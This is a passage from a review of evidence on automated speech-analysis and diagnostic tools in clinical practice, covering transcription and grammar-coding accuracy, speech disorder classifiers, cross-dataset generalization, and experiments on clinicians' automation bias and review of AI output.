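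Only two children changed band on the second test. The pathologists had placed 24 of the 27 in its lowest band, where a few points more or less did not change a child's band.

Kim and colleagues cite research showing that pathologists also agree less about misarticulated sounds. The 95% figure covers all sounds, so it doesn't show how much of the 30% disagreement comes from the difficulty of judging misarticulated ones. Future studies should report clinicians' agreement separately for correct and incorrect sounds.

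Carl, Rudyk and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Speech Sound Analysis*, found a similar pattern in American English. They tested an algorithm from Amplio Learning Technologies on 3,584 consonants from 395 children and teenagers with speech sound disorders. The algorithm labels each sound "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "unknown". Its agreement with clinicians was above 80% for every consonant when the speaker said it correctly, and lower when the speaker did not. Agreement between clinicians also varied with the difficulty of the sound.

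Carl and colleagues consider the algorithm promising for practice at home, even without a clinician present. It may well keep children practicing, but it is least dependable when a child makes a mistake and needs feedback. The "unknown" label gives the clinician a useful list of sounds to check, though the list won't include mistakes that the algorithm marked as correct with high confidence.

### Grammatical errors in children's stories

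In *TalkTag*, Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues (2026) built a program that marks grammatical errors in transcripts. In "Yesterday I walk to school", for example, it adds a code for the missing past-tense ending and records the intended word, "walked". They adapted a small language model using stories told by children aged four and five, plus invented examples of the rarer errors.

In a test on 687 new utterances, the program's output matched the reference exactly for 93.6%, though a program that never marked anything would have scored 87%, because 600 of the utterances contained no errors. In the 87 utterances with errors, 91% of the labels the actual program added were right, but it found only 76% of the errors.

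More than half of the program's apparent mistakes were debatable. In a blinded review of the 44 utterances on which the program and the human labels disagreed, both versions were acceptable in 20 cases and the program's was better in five.

The researchers then ran the program on 13,637 more utterances from the same collection and checked every error it marked. About 16% of the labels they reviewed were wrong, mostly because the program had marked an error where there was none. They also checked 2,200 utterances that it had left unmarked and found seven probable misses, or 0.3%. In the earlier test, it had missed at least 21 errors in 687 utterances, or about 3%.

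Part of this gap arises because some of the earlier misses were debatable and errors seem to have been rarer in the new material. But the reviewers may also have overlooked errors in utterances where the program had marked none, as clinicians could easily do.

The program's most consistent mistake involved verbs without endings. When a child says "he walk", the missing ending could be the past "-ed" or the present "-s", and often only the rest of the story shows which. In 16 of 17 cases that the researchers discuss, the program marked a missing "-s" although the context called for the past tense. Eight of those cases involved verbs such as "hurt" and "put", which don't change in the past tense. In a story about yesterday, "he hurt his knee" is correct, so marking a missing "-s" would add an error the child didn't make.

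These labels are the ones to check first because a clinician might use them to choose "-ed" or "-s" as a therapy target for a child with developmental language disorder.

### Naming errors in aphasia

*LeCoder* (Hu, DuVal and colleagues, 2026) automated the coding of picture-naming responses. If the picture shows a cat, "dog" is an error of meaning, "mat" is an error of sound, "rat" is both and "bread" is neither. Non-words have separate categories for those that resemble the target ("cak") and those that do not ("choko"). The program estimates how similar the response and target are in meaning from the contexts in which each usually appears, and how similar they are in sound from the number of phoneme changes needed to turn one into the other. It then applies a cutoff to each estimate.

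Two laboratories had collected and hand-coded two sets of responses, 22,649 from 38 people with aphasia and 10,362 from another 12. The program agreed with the human codes on about 89% of responses in each set. When it used one laboratory's cutoffs for the other's patients, agreement fell only slightly, to 86% and 87%. Agreement for individual patients, however, ranged from 73% to 98%.

The program's categories include correct answers, which are easy to code, so agreement on the errors alone may be lower than 89%. Two research assistants coded each response and reconciled their differences, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed beforehand, so it is hard to say how close the program comes to a human coder.

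The program clearly made some of the remaining errors. It coded "church" for "cross" as unrelated, because "cross" has so many other meanings, and it missed that a flower is a plant. The assistants made mistakes too. They sometimes coded the same pair of words differently for different patients, and they marked "asp" for "snake" as unrelated, presumably because they didn't know an asp is a snake.

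Other cases are a matter of opinion. The program coded "bed" for "bread" as an error of both sound and meaning, probably because of the phrase "bed and breakfast", while the assistants coded it as a sound error only. Hu and colleagues defend the program's choice. The assistants' simpler code seems more useful for planning therapy, because it points to the patient's trouble with sounds.

The program also needs a person to transcribe each response, including its pronunciation, because ASR is unreliable on sound errors, as the WhisperX test showed. The 89% figure therefore applies after a person has done the most difficult listening.

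### A benchmark for diagnosing children's speech disorders

General-purpose AI models can now suggest a diagnosis directly from a recording. In 2025, Patel and colleagues tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Qwen, on recordings of children. Stanford HAI's *Using AI to Streamline Speech and Language Services for Children* (2025) reports that the best model was about 55% accurate on the most basic task, telling typical from disordered speech. A later study used a version of the data in which 523 of the 926 recordings were of typical speech, so always answering "typical" would have been right for 56% of those recordings.

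The models did even worse on Taiwanese and Cantonese. All the children in those recordings were developing typically, but the models labeled the great majority as disordered. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may have mistaken the tones of these languages for signs of a disorder.

In April 2026, Fürst, Steindl and Schäfer reported much better results on the same benchmark in *Multimodal LLMs are not all you need for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology*. They fine-tuned WavLM, a model that learns from recorded speech rather than text, to classify recordings in steps. The first step separated typical from disordered speech, and only disordered speech went on to models that identified the type of disorder and the symptom.

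They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 children substitute one sound for another and 10 stutter, and a program labels all 100 as substituting. Its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 score is .95 for substitution but 0 for stuttering, so its macro F1 is only .47, which better reflects how poorly it distinguishes the two groups.

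| Task | Best general model in 2025 | Fine-tuned WavLM in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical or disordered speech | .535 | .956 |
| Type of disorder | .318 | .697 |
| Symptom | .222 | .354 |

This pattern suits screening much better than therapy planning, because screening needs only the first distinction, while therapy depends on the details. A child with a lisp may need to learn how to make a sound. A child who can say "t" but replaces it with "p" at the end of words, as in "gape" for "gate", needs to learn where to use the sound. If a program often confuses these two types of disorder, a child could be given the wrong exercises.

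Even for screening, the base rate limits how useful a score of .956 is. About 5% of children have speech sound disorders, so a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 95.6% would be wrong about nearly half of the children it flagged.

The test set was also small, with recordings of 53 speakers, none of whom were in the training data. The researchers trained the model ten times and the scores varied little, but this doesn't show how much they would vary with 53 different children. Some symptoms had only 29 recordings in the whole dataset, which would leave about six for testing, so a few mistakes could greatly change the symptom score. The researchers also appear to have tested the later steps only on disordered speech. In a clinic, the first step would misclassify some typical speech as disordered, which could lower the later steps' scores.

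The benchmark also has no measure of how well clinicians agree with each other. Patel's team labeled the types and symptoms, and one speech-language pathologist checked the labels. When a child had several problems, the team had to choose the most prominent one, and another pathologist might have chosen differently. A score of .697 could therefore be closer to a clinician's performance than it looks, or further from it.

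The 2026 study also does not show that specialized models are still ahead, because Fürst and colleagues compared theirs with the scores published in 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since then.

### Girls, boys and younger children

Nearly all the models in the 2025 study did better on boys' speech than on girls'. Patel and colleagues compared 1,000 recordings of boys with 1,000 of girls and found that the models missed more disorders in girls and also raised more false alarms about them. Lasting speech sound disorders are more common in boys, so the training data may have contained fewer examples of affected girls. A school that relied on such a model would be less likely to offer help to a girl than to a boy with the same problem.

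Fürst and colleagues tried to close the gap between girls and boys by raising or lowering the pitch of some training recordings, so that the models would rely less on pitch. WavLM then scored .961 for girls and .949 for boys at telling typical from disordered speech, a difference well within the variation between training runs. It scored .825 for girls and .662 for boys at identifying the type of disorder. That gap had reversed and was slightly larger than the one they quote for a leading 2025 model (.267 for girls and .396 for boys). A smaller model, wav2vec2-base, still did better on boys in all three tasks.

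The researchers conclude that shifting the pitch reduces gender bias. That conclusion seems reasonable for the basic screening task, but they report no results for the same models without pitch shifting, so the improvement could have come from using a different kind of model.

In the 2025 tests, the models that worked directly from audio were noticeably worse at identifying symptoms in children aged five to seven than in older children. A screening tool particularly needs to work well for the younger group because early treatment depends on finding the problem early.

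### Why accuracy falls on new populations

The strongest evidence for a classifier comes from external validation, or testing it on people from a different place or study. In a good example, published in *JAMA Neurology* in June 2026, Joseph Colonel and colleagues analyzed 30-second clips from ordinary primary care visits by older adults with no diagnosed cognitive problems. They developed their models on 787 patients in New York and validated them on another 179 in Chicago, according to Medical Dialogues' *Voice Analysis During Primary Care Visits May Help Detect Undiagnosed Cognitive Impairment*. They compared the results with the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking.

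According to Awesome Capital (2026), which reposted a news report on the study, the model had a sensitivity of 68.2% and a specificity of 63.6%. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen person with impairment higher than one without, was .733; guessing would give .5. The AUC was similar in Chicago.

The result was repeated in a second city, which most speech classifiers have not shown, but accuracy was modest in both cities. Only 30.4% of positive results were correct, and Psychiatric News reports that this would fall to 16% in a clinic where 10% of patients were impaired instead of 20%. The researchers suggest using the tool to choose patients for a brief test such as the Montreal assessment. This is sensible if the test is quick, but the tool would still miss nearly a third of patients with impairment.

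The Chicago and New York patients were also doing the same task, talking to a doctor. Classifiers face a harder test when the task or language changes. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, used four datasets of people with and without cognitive impairment, three in Mandarin and one in English. The recordings included picture descriptions, conversation and other tasks. The researchers trained a classifier on three datasets, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each had been the test set. The AUC of their main text-based classifier averaged .769 but ranged from .968 on one dataset to .520 on another. Clinicians for the group with the .520 result could have learned almost nothing from the average about how well the classifier would work for them.

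Measures that clinicians might expect to be dependable were inconsistent across the four datasets. The impaired group was silent for a larger share of the time than the healthy group in three datasets and a smaller share in the fourth. It spoke faster in two datasets and more slowly in the other two. Of the 70 measures, 59 were higher in the impaired group in at least one dataset and lower in at least one other.

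That figure needs careful interpretation because Lu and colleagues counted any difference in direction, however small. A measure unrelated to dementia would have about a seven-in-eight chance of pointing both ways across four datasets, so chance alone would produce about 61 such measures out of 70. The count therefore doesn't prove that the signs of dementia reverse from one setting to another, but it does mean most of these measures are poor grounds for judging a patient in a new setting. A few measures were consistent. In all four datasets, the impaired group used a larger share of pronouns and other function words.

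A classifier can also learn features of a dataset that have nothing to do with the disease. In *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the loss of accuracy on new data to this problem. For example, if a study recorded most of its patients in a hospital and most of its healthy volunteers at home, a classifier could score well by recognizing where each recording was made.

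In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026), classifiers trained on original recordings did better on an independent dataset than those trained on versions with the noise removed. Cleaning can still raise scores on the dataset it was applied to, so a developer who tested only on that dataset could choose the version that works worse elsewhere.

Age can distort a classifier's results in the same way. If the patients in a study are older than the healthy volunteers, the software may learn to detect older voices. Shukla (2026) recommends that researchers also report how well age and other demographic data alone predict the diagnosis. If these predictions are as accurate as the classifier's, using the recordings has not improved accuracy.

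Some models remain fairly accurate on new data, however. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) trained models on one dataset and tested them on others. Models trained on English recordings for Alzheimer's disease or depression mostly kept F1 scores above 70% to 80%, which the paper attributes to the similar tasks and shared language. Models did poorly when the language or the task changed. An English-speaking memory clinic that uses the same picture description task as the developers can therefore expect to lose less accuracy than a clinic that uses the tool on free conversation or with patients who speak another language.

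## Experiments on clinicians who work with automated advice

Accuracy tests compare a tool's output with an expert's, but what happens to a patient also depends on how the clinician uses that output. A clinician can correct errors in a transcript or dismiss an accurate warning. Researchers can measure both behaviors if they control the advice, because they then know which advice is wrong.

### What the experiments compare

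In the standard design, researchers give every clinician the same cases and decide at random who receives correct advice, wrong advice or none. Suppose speech-language pathologists judge 80% of recordings correctly without advice, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The fall from 80% to 60% is the effect of automation bias.

In this example, correct advice raises the pathologists' score by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 20, so the tool helps overall if it is wrong less than a third of the time. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, the pathologists would average 87%. If the researchers made half of the advice wrong to get enough errors to study, the average would be 75% and the same tool would seem harmful.

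Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish commission errors, in which people adopt wrong output, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. A clinician makes a commission error by accepting "jumped" when the child said "jump", and an omission error by missing a silent block in a passage they skipped because the software marked nothing in it as doubtful.

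Rosbach and colleagues also summarize earlier medical research. In one review, clinicians abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. A meta-analysis of studies on tasks such as reading heart tracings found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong judgment by 26%. The increase is relative, so clinicians who would be wrong in 20% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 25% with wrong advice.

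### Physicians who received planted errors

Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough to protect doctors from its errors. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary reference sources and suggestions from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

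Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Their diagnostic accuracy score also covered the doctor's evidence and proposed next steps. It averaged 84.9% for doctors given error-free suggestions and 73.3% for doctors given some wrong ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

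These averages include the three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, and all the cases were equally hard, accuracy on the three cases with planted errors was about 62%. Using ChatGPT was also optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so the effect on those who read the bad suggestions was probably larger than these averages suggest.

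The trial had no group without AI advice, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than none. Some of the 14-point difference may come from doctors missing the benefit of good advice rather than being misled by flawed advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

People also find it hard to tell when advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the ratings didn't show whether the chatbot had helped or misled a student. Experienced clinicians may do better, but a clinic shouldn't rely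 on reviewers to report when a draft has misled them.

### Pathologists and time pressure

Clinicians in a busy clinic are also short of time. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 microscope images, first by themselves and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

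In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right at first followed wrong advice to a wrong answer. A clinic would want to know how often experts followed the software's advice when they had been right and it was wrong. That rate must be higher than 7%, because the 560 also include estimates in which the expert was wrong at first or the software was right.

Another 29 estimates changed from wrong to correct. This is fewer than the 38 reversals, but the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI than without it. These counts presumably leave out many improvements, since an estimate can get closer to the truth without becoming correct. Some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without any advice, because people who estimate the same image twice don't always give the same answer.

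Time pressure did not make reversals more common, with 19 under the time limit and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the limit, compared with 19.4 without it. The size of that difference is uncertain with so few cases, but it suggests that a clinic could see the usual number of mistakes from hurried reviewers and fail to notice that the mistakes had become more serious.

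The 2026 analysis of the same experiment examined anchoring, in which a number someone has seen pulls their own estimate toward it. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a clinician counts 10 disfluencies, the software reports 20 and the clinician settles on 14, the weight is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced pathologists' final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and that the AI's influence was greater under time pressure.

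Averaging one's own estimate with good, independent advice is often sensible, but it works poorly when the advice is wrong in a consistent direction, as ASR is with filled pauses. A clinician who heard 20 "um"s and saw 4 in the draft would arrive at 12 by averaging, although the draft is probably the less accurate source.

Experts with more professional experience depended less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Experts who were more confident while using the AI tended to depend on it more. A reviewer may therefore be confident in a corrected transcript partly because the software's output matched their own judgment.

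### A depression score from speech

Feng and Chaspari (2024), in *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech*, studied how people in mental health fields react to an automatic judgment of a voice. Their software estimates the probability of depression from the sound of a speaker's vowels. It had a sensitivity of 80% and a macro F1 of .65 on the development data.

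Ten graduate students, most of them in psychology, each listened to four interviews and said whether they thought the speaker was depressed. Chance decided which of three displays they saw:

- three students had the audio and subtitles
- three also saw the software's probability of depression
- four saw the probability, how much each utterance had contributed to it, and a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's energy at each pitch) with the influential parts highlighted

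The students with the full display reported the lowest workload. They were about as confident in their decisions as those without AI, while the students who saw only the probability were less confident. After all four interviews, the students trusted the full display more than the probability alone, although they found it more complex. One explanation is that people become less sure of themselves when an unexplained number conflicts with what they heard.

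These are averages of three or four people, and Feng and Chaspari ran no significance tests, so one unusually confident student could have produced the pattern. The pilot also can't show whether the software improved the students' judgment, because the article doesn't report how accurate their decisions were. The software's output matched the speakers' questionnaire scores on all four recordings, so the students had no software errors to catch.

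The interviews with the students are more informative. One was puzzled that the software put the probability of depression at 0.65 while the speaker was discussing something positive. Another said she would still check the patient against the standard diagnostic criteria, whatever the software estimated. A third worried about people whose speech has an unusual rhythm.

The first of these reactions shows how difficult such a score is to review. The student compared the score with the speaker's words, but the software had based it on the sound of the vowels, and a depressed person can talk about something pleasant. Her doubt may have been justified, but she could not tell from the subtitles. Students found the spectrogram, which was meant to help, hard to interpret without more training and practice.

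### Alerts during emergency calls

A much larger experiment took place in Copenhagen, where nurses and paramedics answer emergency calls. When someone's heart has stopped, the dispatcher has to recognize this from what the caller says and start giving instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help. The software transcribed each call live and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second.

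From September 2018 to the end of 2019, the software raised an alert on 5,242 eligible calls. It randomly either displayed the alert on the dispatcher's screen or recorded it without showing it. The researchers then used a national registry to confirm which patients had had a cardiac arrest. They excluded the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which CPR had already begun, which left 654 calls.

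| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for recognition runs from about 2 points worse with the alert to 7 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

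The trial also had less chance of finding a difference than its designers expected. They had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but the dispatchers who saw no alerts missed only 9.5% of the cardiac arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have produced a smaller difference than planned. Dispatchers recognized only 77.5% of arrests across all calls, but the trial included only calls on which the software had raised an alert, and signs clear enough for the software to detect were probably clear to the dispatcher too.

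The alerts appeared on average 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognized the arrest. When the software hid the alerts, the gap was 22 seconds. If the dispatchers had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognized the 22 arrests in their group that they missed and responded to the rest about 20 seconds sooner.

The dispatchers had good reason to hesitate, because only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, whereas the dispatchers were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected a cardiac arrest. The software did find more of the arrests (85.0% against 77.5%). It gave no reason for an alert, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher couldn't see which words had triggered it. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given the dispatchers more training, and called for a more specific model. Their results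 don't show which of these factors mattered most.

Acting on every alert in both groups would have led to 54 more recognized arrests and 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 extra responses per arrest. It would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Many emergency services would probably accept that increase because seconds matter in an arrest, but a speech clinic with a long waiting list might be unwilling to do 28 needless assessments to find one more affected child.

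The trial is evidence that people relied too little on software, the opposite of automation bias. It can't measure automation bias, because the main comparison left out false alerts, which dispatchers might have believed. It also can't show whether dispatchers became less alert when the software raised no alarm, which would matter for the 15% of arrests the software missed. A clinic that asks clinicians to check only flagged passages would need to know about both effects.

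### Planting errors in a transcript

None of these trials involved correcting a transcript. To measure how well speech-language pathologists do this, researchers could take accurate transcripts of real recordings and add errors, some obvious and some that make the patient's speech look normal. They would have other pathologists transcribe the same recordings from scratch, to see whether correcting a draft leaves more errors.

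Some transcripts should contain no planted errors, because reviewers can also change correct words. The researchers should record how much of the audio each pathologist replays, since reading alone won't reveal a plausible wrong word.

A clinic could run a small version of such an experiment by planting errors in transcripts that its own staff review. A reviewer who finds 30 of 40 planted errors has missed 25%, but with so few errors the true miss rate could plausibly be from 14% to 40%. The clinic would need to test each reviewer on several transcripts before it could compare reviewers.

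### Whether a reviewer can make a better tool worse

If a tool is more accurate than the person checking it, some of that person's corrections will be mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

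The result depended heavily on which of them that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54. Two tasks from the same research team, with the same sort of participants and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
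| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for displays like the one in the depression pilot.

The average loss may be slightly exaggerated, because whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone probably did so partly by luck, which made that score harder to beat. The experiments ranged from doctors reading scans to online workers judging reviews, and the effects varied widely. But the loss of 0.54 when the AI was better than the human is too large to dismiss.

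Later medical results are broadly similar. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, so the physicians with access to it apparently made little use of good advice.

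Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it is likely to make care worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They blame experts' distrust of algorithms and the loss of skill that comes with relying on software. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, though this does not show that the teams did worse.

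Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the co-authors also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

Microsoft's study in *Science*, published that October, strengthens the evidence for the premise. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians. Park (2026), in the Korean news article *Better Than Doctors*, adds that physicians without references got 22% of the hard cases right,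 and notes the objection that specialists would handle such cases in a real hospital.

The study compared Microsoft's diagnostic system with physicians working without it. No physicians reviewed the system's answers, so the study doesn't show whether review would raise or lower the system's 83% score. The simulation also didn't establish effects on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study with real patients.

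Some arithmetic shows what a reviewer would have to do to help:

change in accuracy = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those the reviewer fixes) − (share that are right × share of those the reviewer spoils)

If the system is right in 83% of cases, a physician who corrected 30% of its errors would raise accuracy by about 5 points. Changing more than 6% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain. A physician who gets 36% of such cases right when working alone would often disagree with the system, and could easily exceed that 6%.

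### How far the objection reaches into speech

Correcting a transcript differs from second-guessing a diagnosis because the clinician can replay the recording. If a 2,000-word draft has 200 wrong words, a reviewer who fixes only half of them still improves it as long as they introduce fewer than 100 new errors. People seldom change a word that matches what they hear, so careful review should nearly always help.

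People also still seem to be better than software at hearing disordered speech. In the WhisperX test, speech-language pathologists agreed with each other more often than with the software. Transcription is therefore among the tasks where Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and software did best. The comparison somewhat favors people, because such tests treat what the experts wrote down as the correct answer.

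The argument fails if the reviewer doesn't listen to the recording. Someone correcting a transcript from memory has no better evidence than the software had, and may fix a patient's grammatical errors that the draft had transcribed accurately. Even a reviewer who does listen has usually read the draft first. If the pathologists' anchoring carries over to sound, reading "dishwasher" in the draft could make a slurred "wishdasher" harder to hear, though an experiment on images can't establish that.

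A reviewer can only partly check grammar labels against a recording, which can show whether a child said "walk" or "walked", but not always whether the child meant the past tense. In some disagreements over the TalkTag program's grammar labels, the human coder was wrong, so a reviewer who always overruled the program would have made a few transcripts worse.

Replaying the recording helps much less when a clinician is checking a suggested diagnosis. The clinician can hear whether a patient mentioned the sink, but not whether a 65% probability of depression is right. The objection to clinician review would apply in full if a classifier were clearly better than clinicians at this, but most published speech classifiers haven't been shown to be. General diagnostic systems have improved quickly, though, and a clinic that justifies review by the weakness of today's classifiers will need another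 reason if they improve.

There is also evidence that people can improve on the accuracy of a strong tool. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two make different mistakes that tend to cancel out. This is a good argument for getting a clinician's opinion, but a weaker one for letting a single clinician overrule the software. The benefit also depends on the two judgments being at least partly independent, and seeing the software's answer first makes the clinician's judgment less so.

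Accuracy isn't the only thing patients are owed. Someone has to explain a diagnosis to a family, hear their objections and answer for any mistake. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support physicians' judgment, not replace it, according to Medical Economics.

This is a sound reason for making a clinician responsible, but it doesn't follow that the clinician should be able to change every output. A clinician can also be responsible for choosing a tool, checking its error rates and withdrawing it when it fails. If case-by-case review made diagnoses less accurate, it would harm patients' health for the sake of accountability, and patients could reasonably prefer that the clinician oversee the tool without reviewing each case.

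Making clinicians responsible for a decision also doesn't protect anyone unless they have the time and evidence to find the error. The Copenhagen dispatchers made the final decision on every call. In the group with alerts, they missed 22 cardiac arrests, all of which the software had flagged on their screens.

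## Speech tools in clinics and what clinicians report

The Copenhagen trial tested software on real emergency calls, but most of the other experiments gave clinicians prepared cases and time to work through them. Researchers who observe clinics can see how clinicians use a tool with their own patients and a full schedule.

Observational studies in clinics usually lack a comparison group. If notes take less time after a clinic adopts a tool, the cause could be the tool, a new template or a quiet month. Clinics also rarely have a reference transcript, so researchers usually can't count the errors that clinicians miss.

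Much of the evidence from clinics concerns AI scribes. These tools record an appointment, transcribe it with ASR and use a language model to draft the clinician's note. The draft is a summary, so it can omit or invent things even when the transcript is perfect. Apart from that, checking the draft is much like checking a language sample.

### An AI scribe at a children's clinic

KidsAbility, a pediatric rehabilitation clinic in southern Ontario, piloted MutuoHealth's scribe, AutoScribe (not the Autoscribe that Barrett and colleagues tested). Tuinstra (2025), in *Analysis of Limitations of AI Tools for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology Documentation*, interviewed the speech-language pathologists who took part. The tool had helped therapists in some other disciplines, but it seemed unable to recognize speech therapy strategies or follow play-based appointments.

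When a child pushes a toy car and says "tar go", a therapist might answer, "Yes, the car is going!" to model the correct sentence, but in a transcript this looks like small talk.

Sessions for practicing speech sounds were a particular problem because the tool seemed unable to judge a child's articulation from the transcript. If a child says "tar" for "car", ASR may correct it to "car", and even if it writes "tar", the transcript doesn't show the language model how close the child came to a "k".

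Tuinstra chose ten appointments from an extended pilot, each with its recording, transcript, AI draft and final note, and tried to improve the transcripts and the notes separately.

Tuinstra built a new ASR process around Whisper, but it did not significantly improve the transcripts. Tuinstra therefore transcribed the recordings by hand and used those transcripts to test the note-writing.

To produce the notes, Tuinstra gave Llama 3.3, a general language model, background material prepared with the clinic's pathologists. The material included note templates, definitions of key concepts and information about speech data, tailored to the type of appointment. Tuinstra revised it over several rounds as clinicians rated the results. The notes were better than those the model wrote without the material, but the clinicians had time for only a limited number of ratings.

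The model also tended to repeat information from a child's earlier notes when given them as examples. A therapist would need to watch for this, because last month's progress could appear in today's note and seem believable.

To give the language model information about articulation, Tuinstra cut the child's attempts at the target sound out of the recording of one appointment and sorted them by quality. One scoring method used spectrograms to measure how far each attempt was from a correct production. Another, which predicted the quality of the attempts best, used the internal signals of an ASR model that recognizes individual speech sounds. When the language model was given the resulting scores, its note described the child's articulation correctly.

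This result is promising, but it comes from a single appointment, and the improvement in the notes depended on accurate transcripts typed by hand, which a clinic would not routinely have. KidsAbility's own summary is more favorable. It reports better notes and lists speaker-separated transcription as a feature of the system, but omits that the automatic transcripts failed to improve. It does name better transcription as a goal for later work.

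### Errors from dictation to signature

The KidsAbility pilot shows how drafts can fail, but not how many errors remain after a clinician checks them. The clearest measurement of those remaining errors comes from a study of an older kind of tool. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at hospitals in two US health systems. Speech recognition software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it.

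The researchers transcribed the original recordings themselves and compared each version of the note with what the physician had said. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| | ASR draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
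| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of errors by 94%, and the physicians reduced the remaining errors by 29%. Among those remaining errors, the physicians cut the clinically significant ones by about half, so they seem to have concentrated on them.

One error left in a signed note was a missing "as needed" in an order for the opioid oxycodone. Without those words, the note had the patient taking it every four hours for pain, and nothing in the sentence looked wrong.

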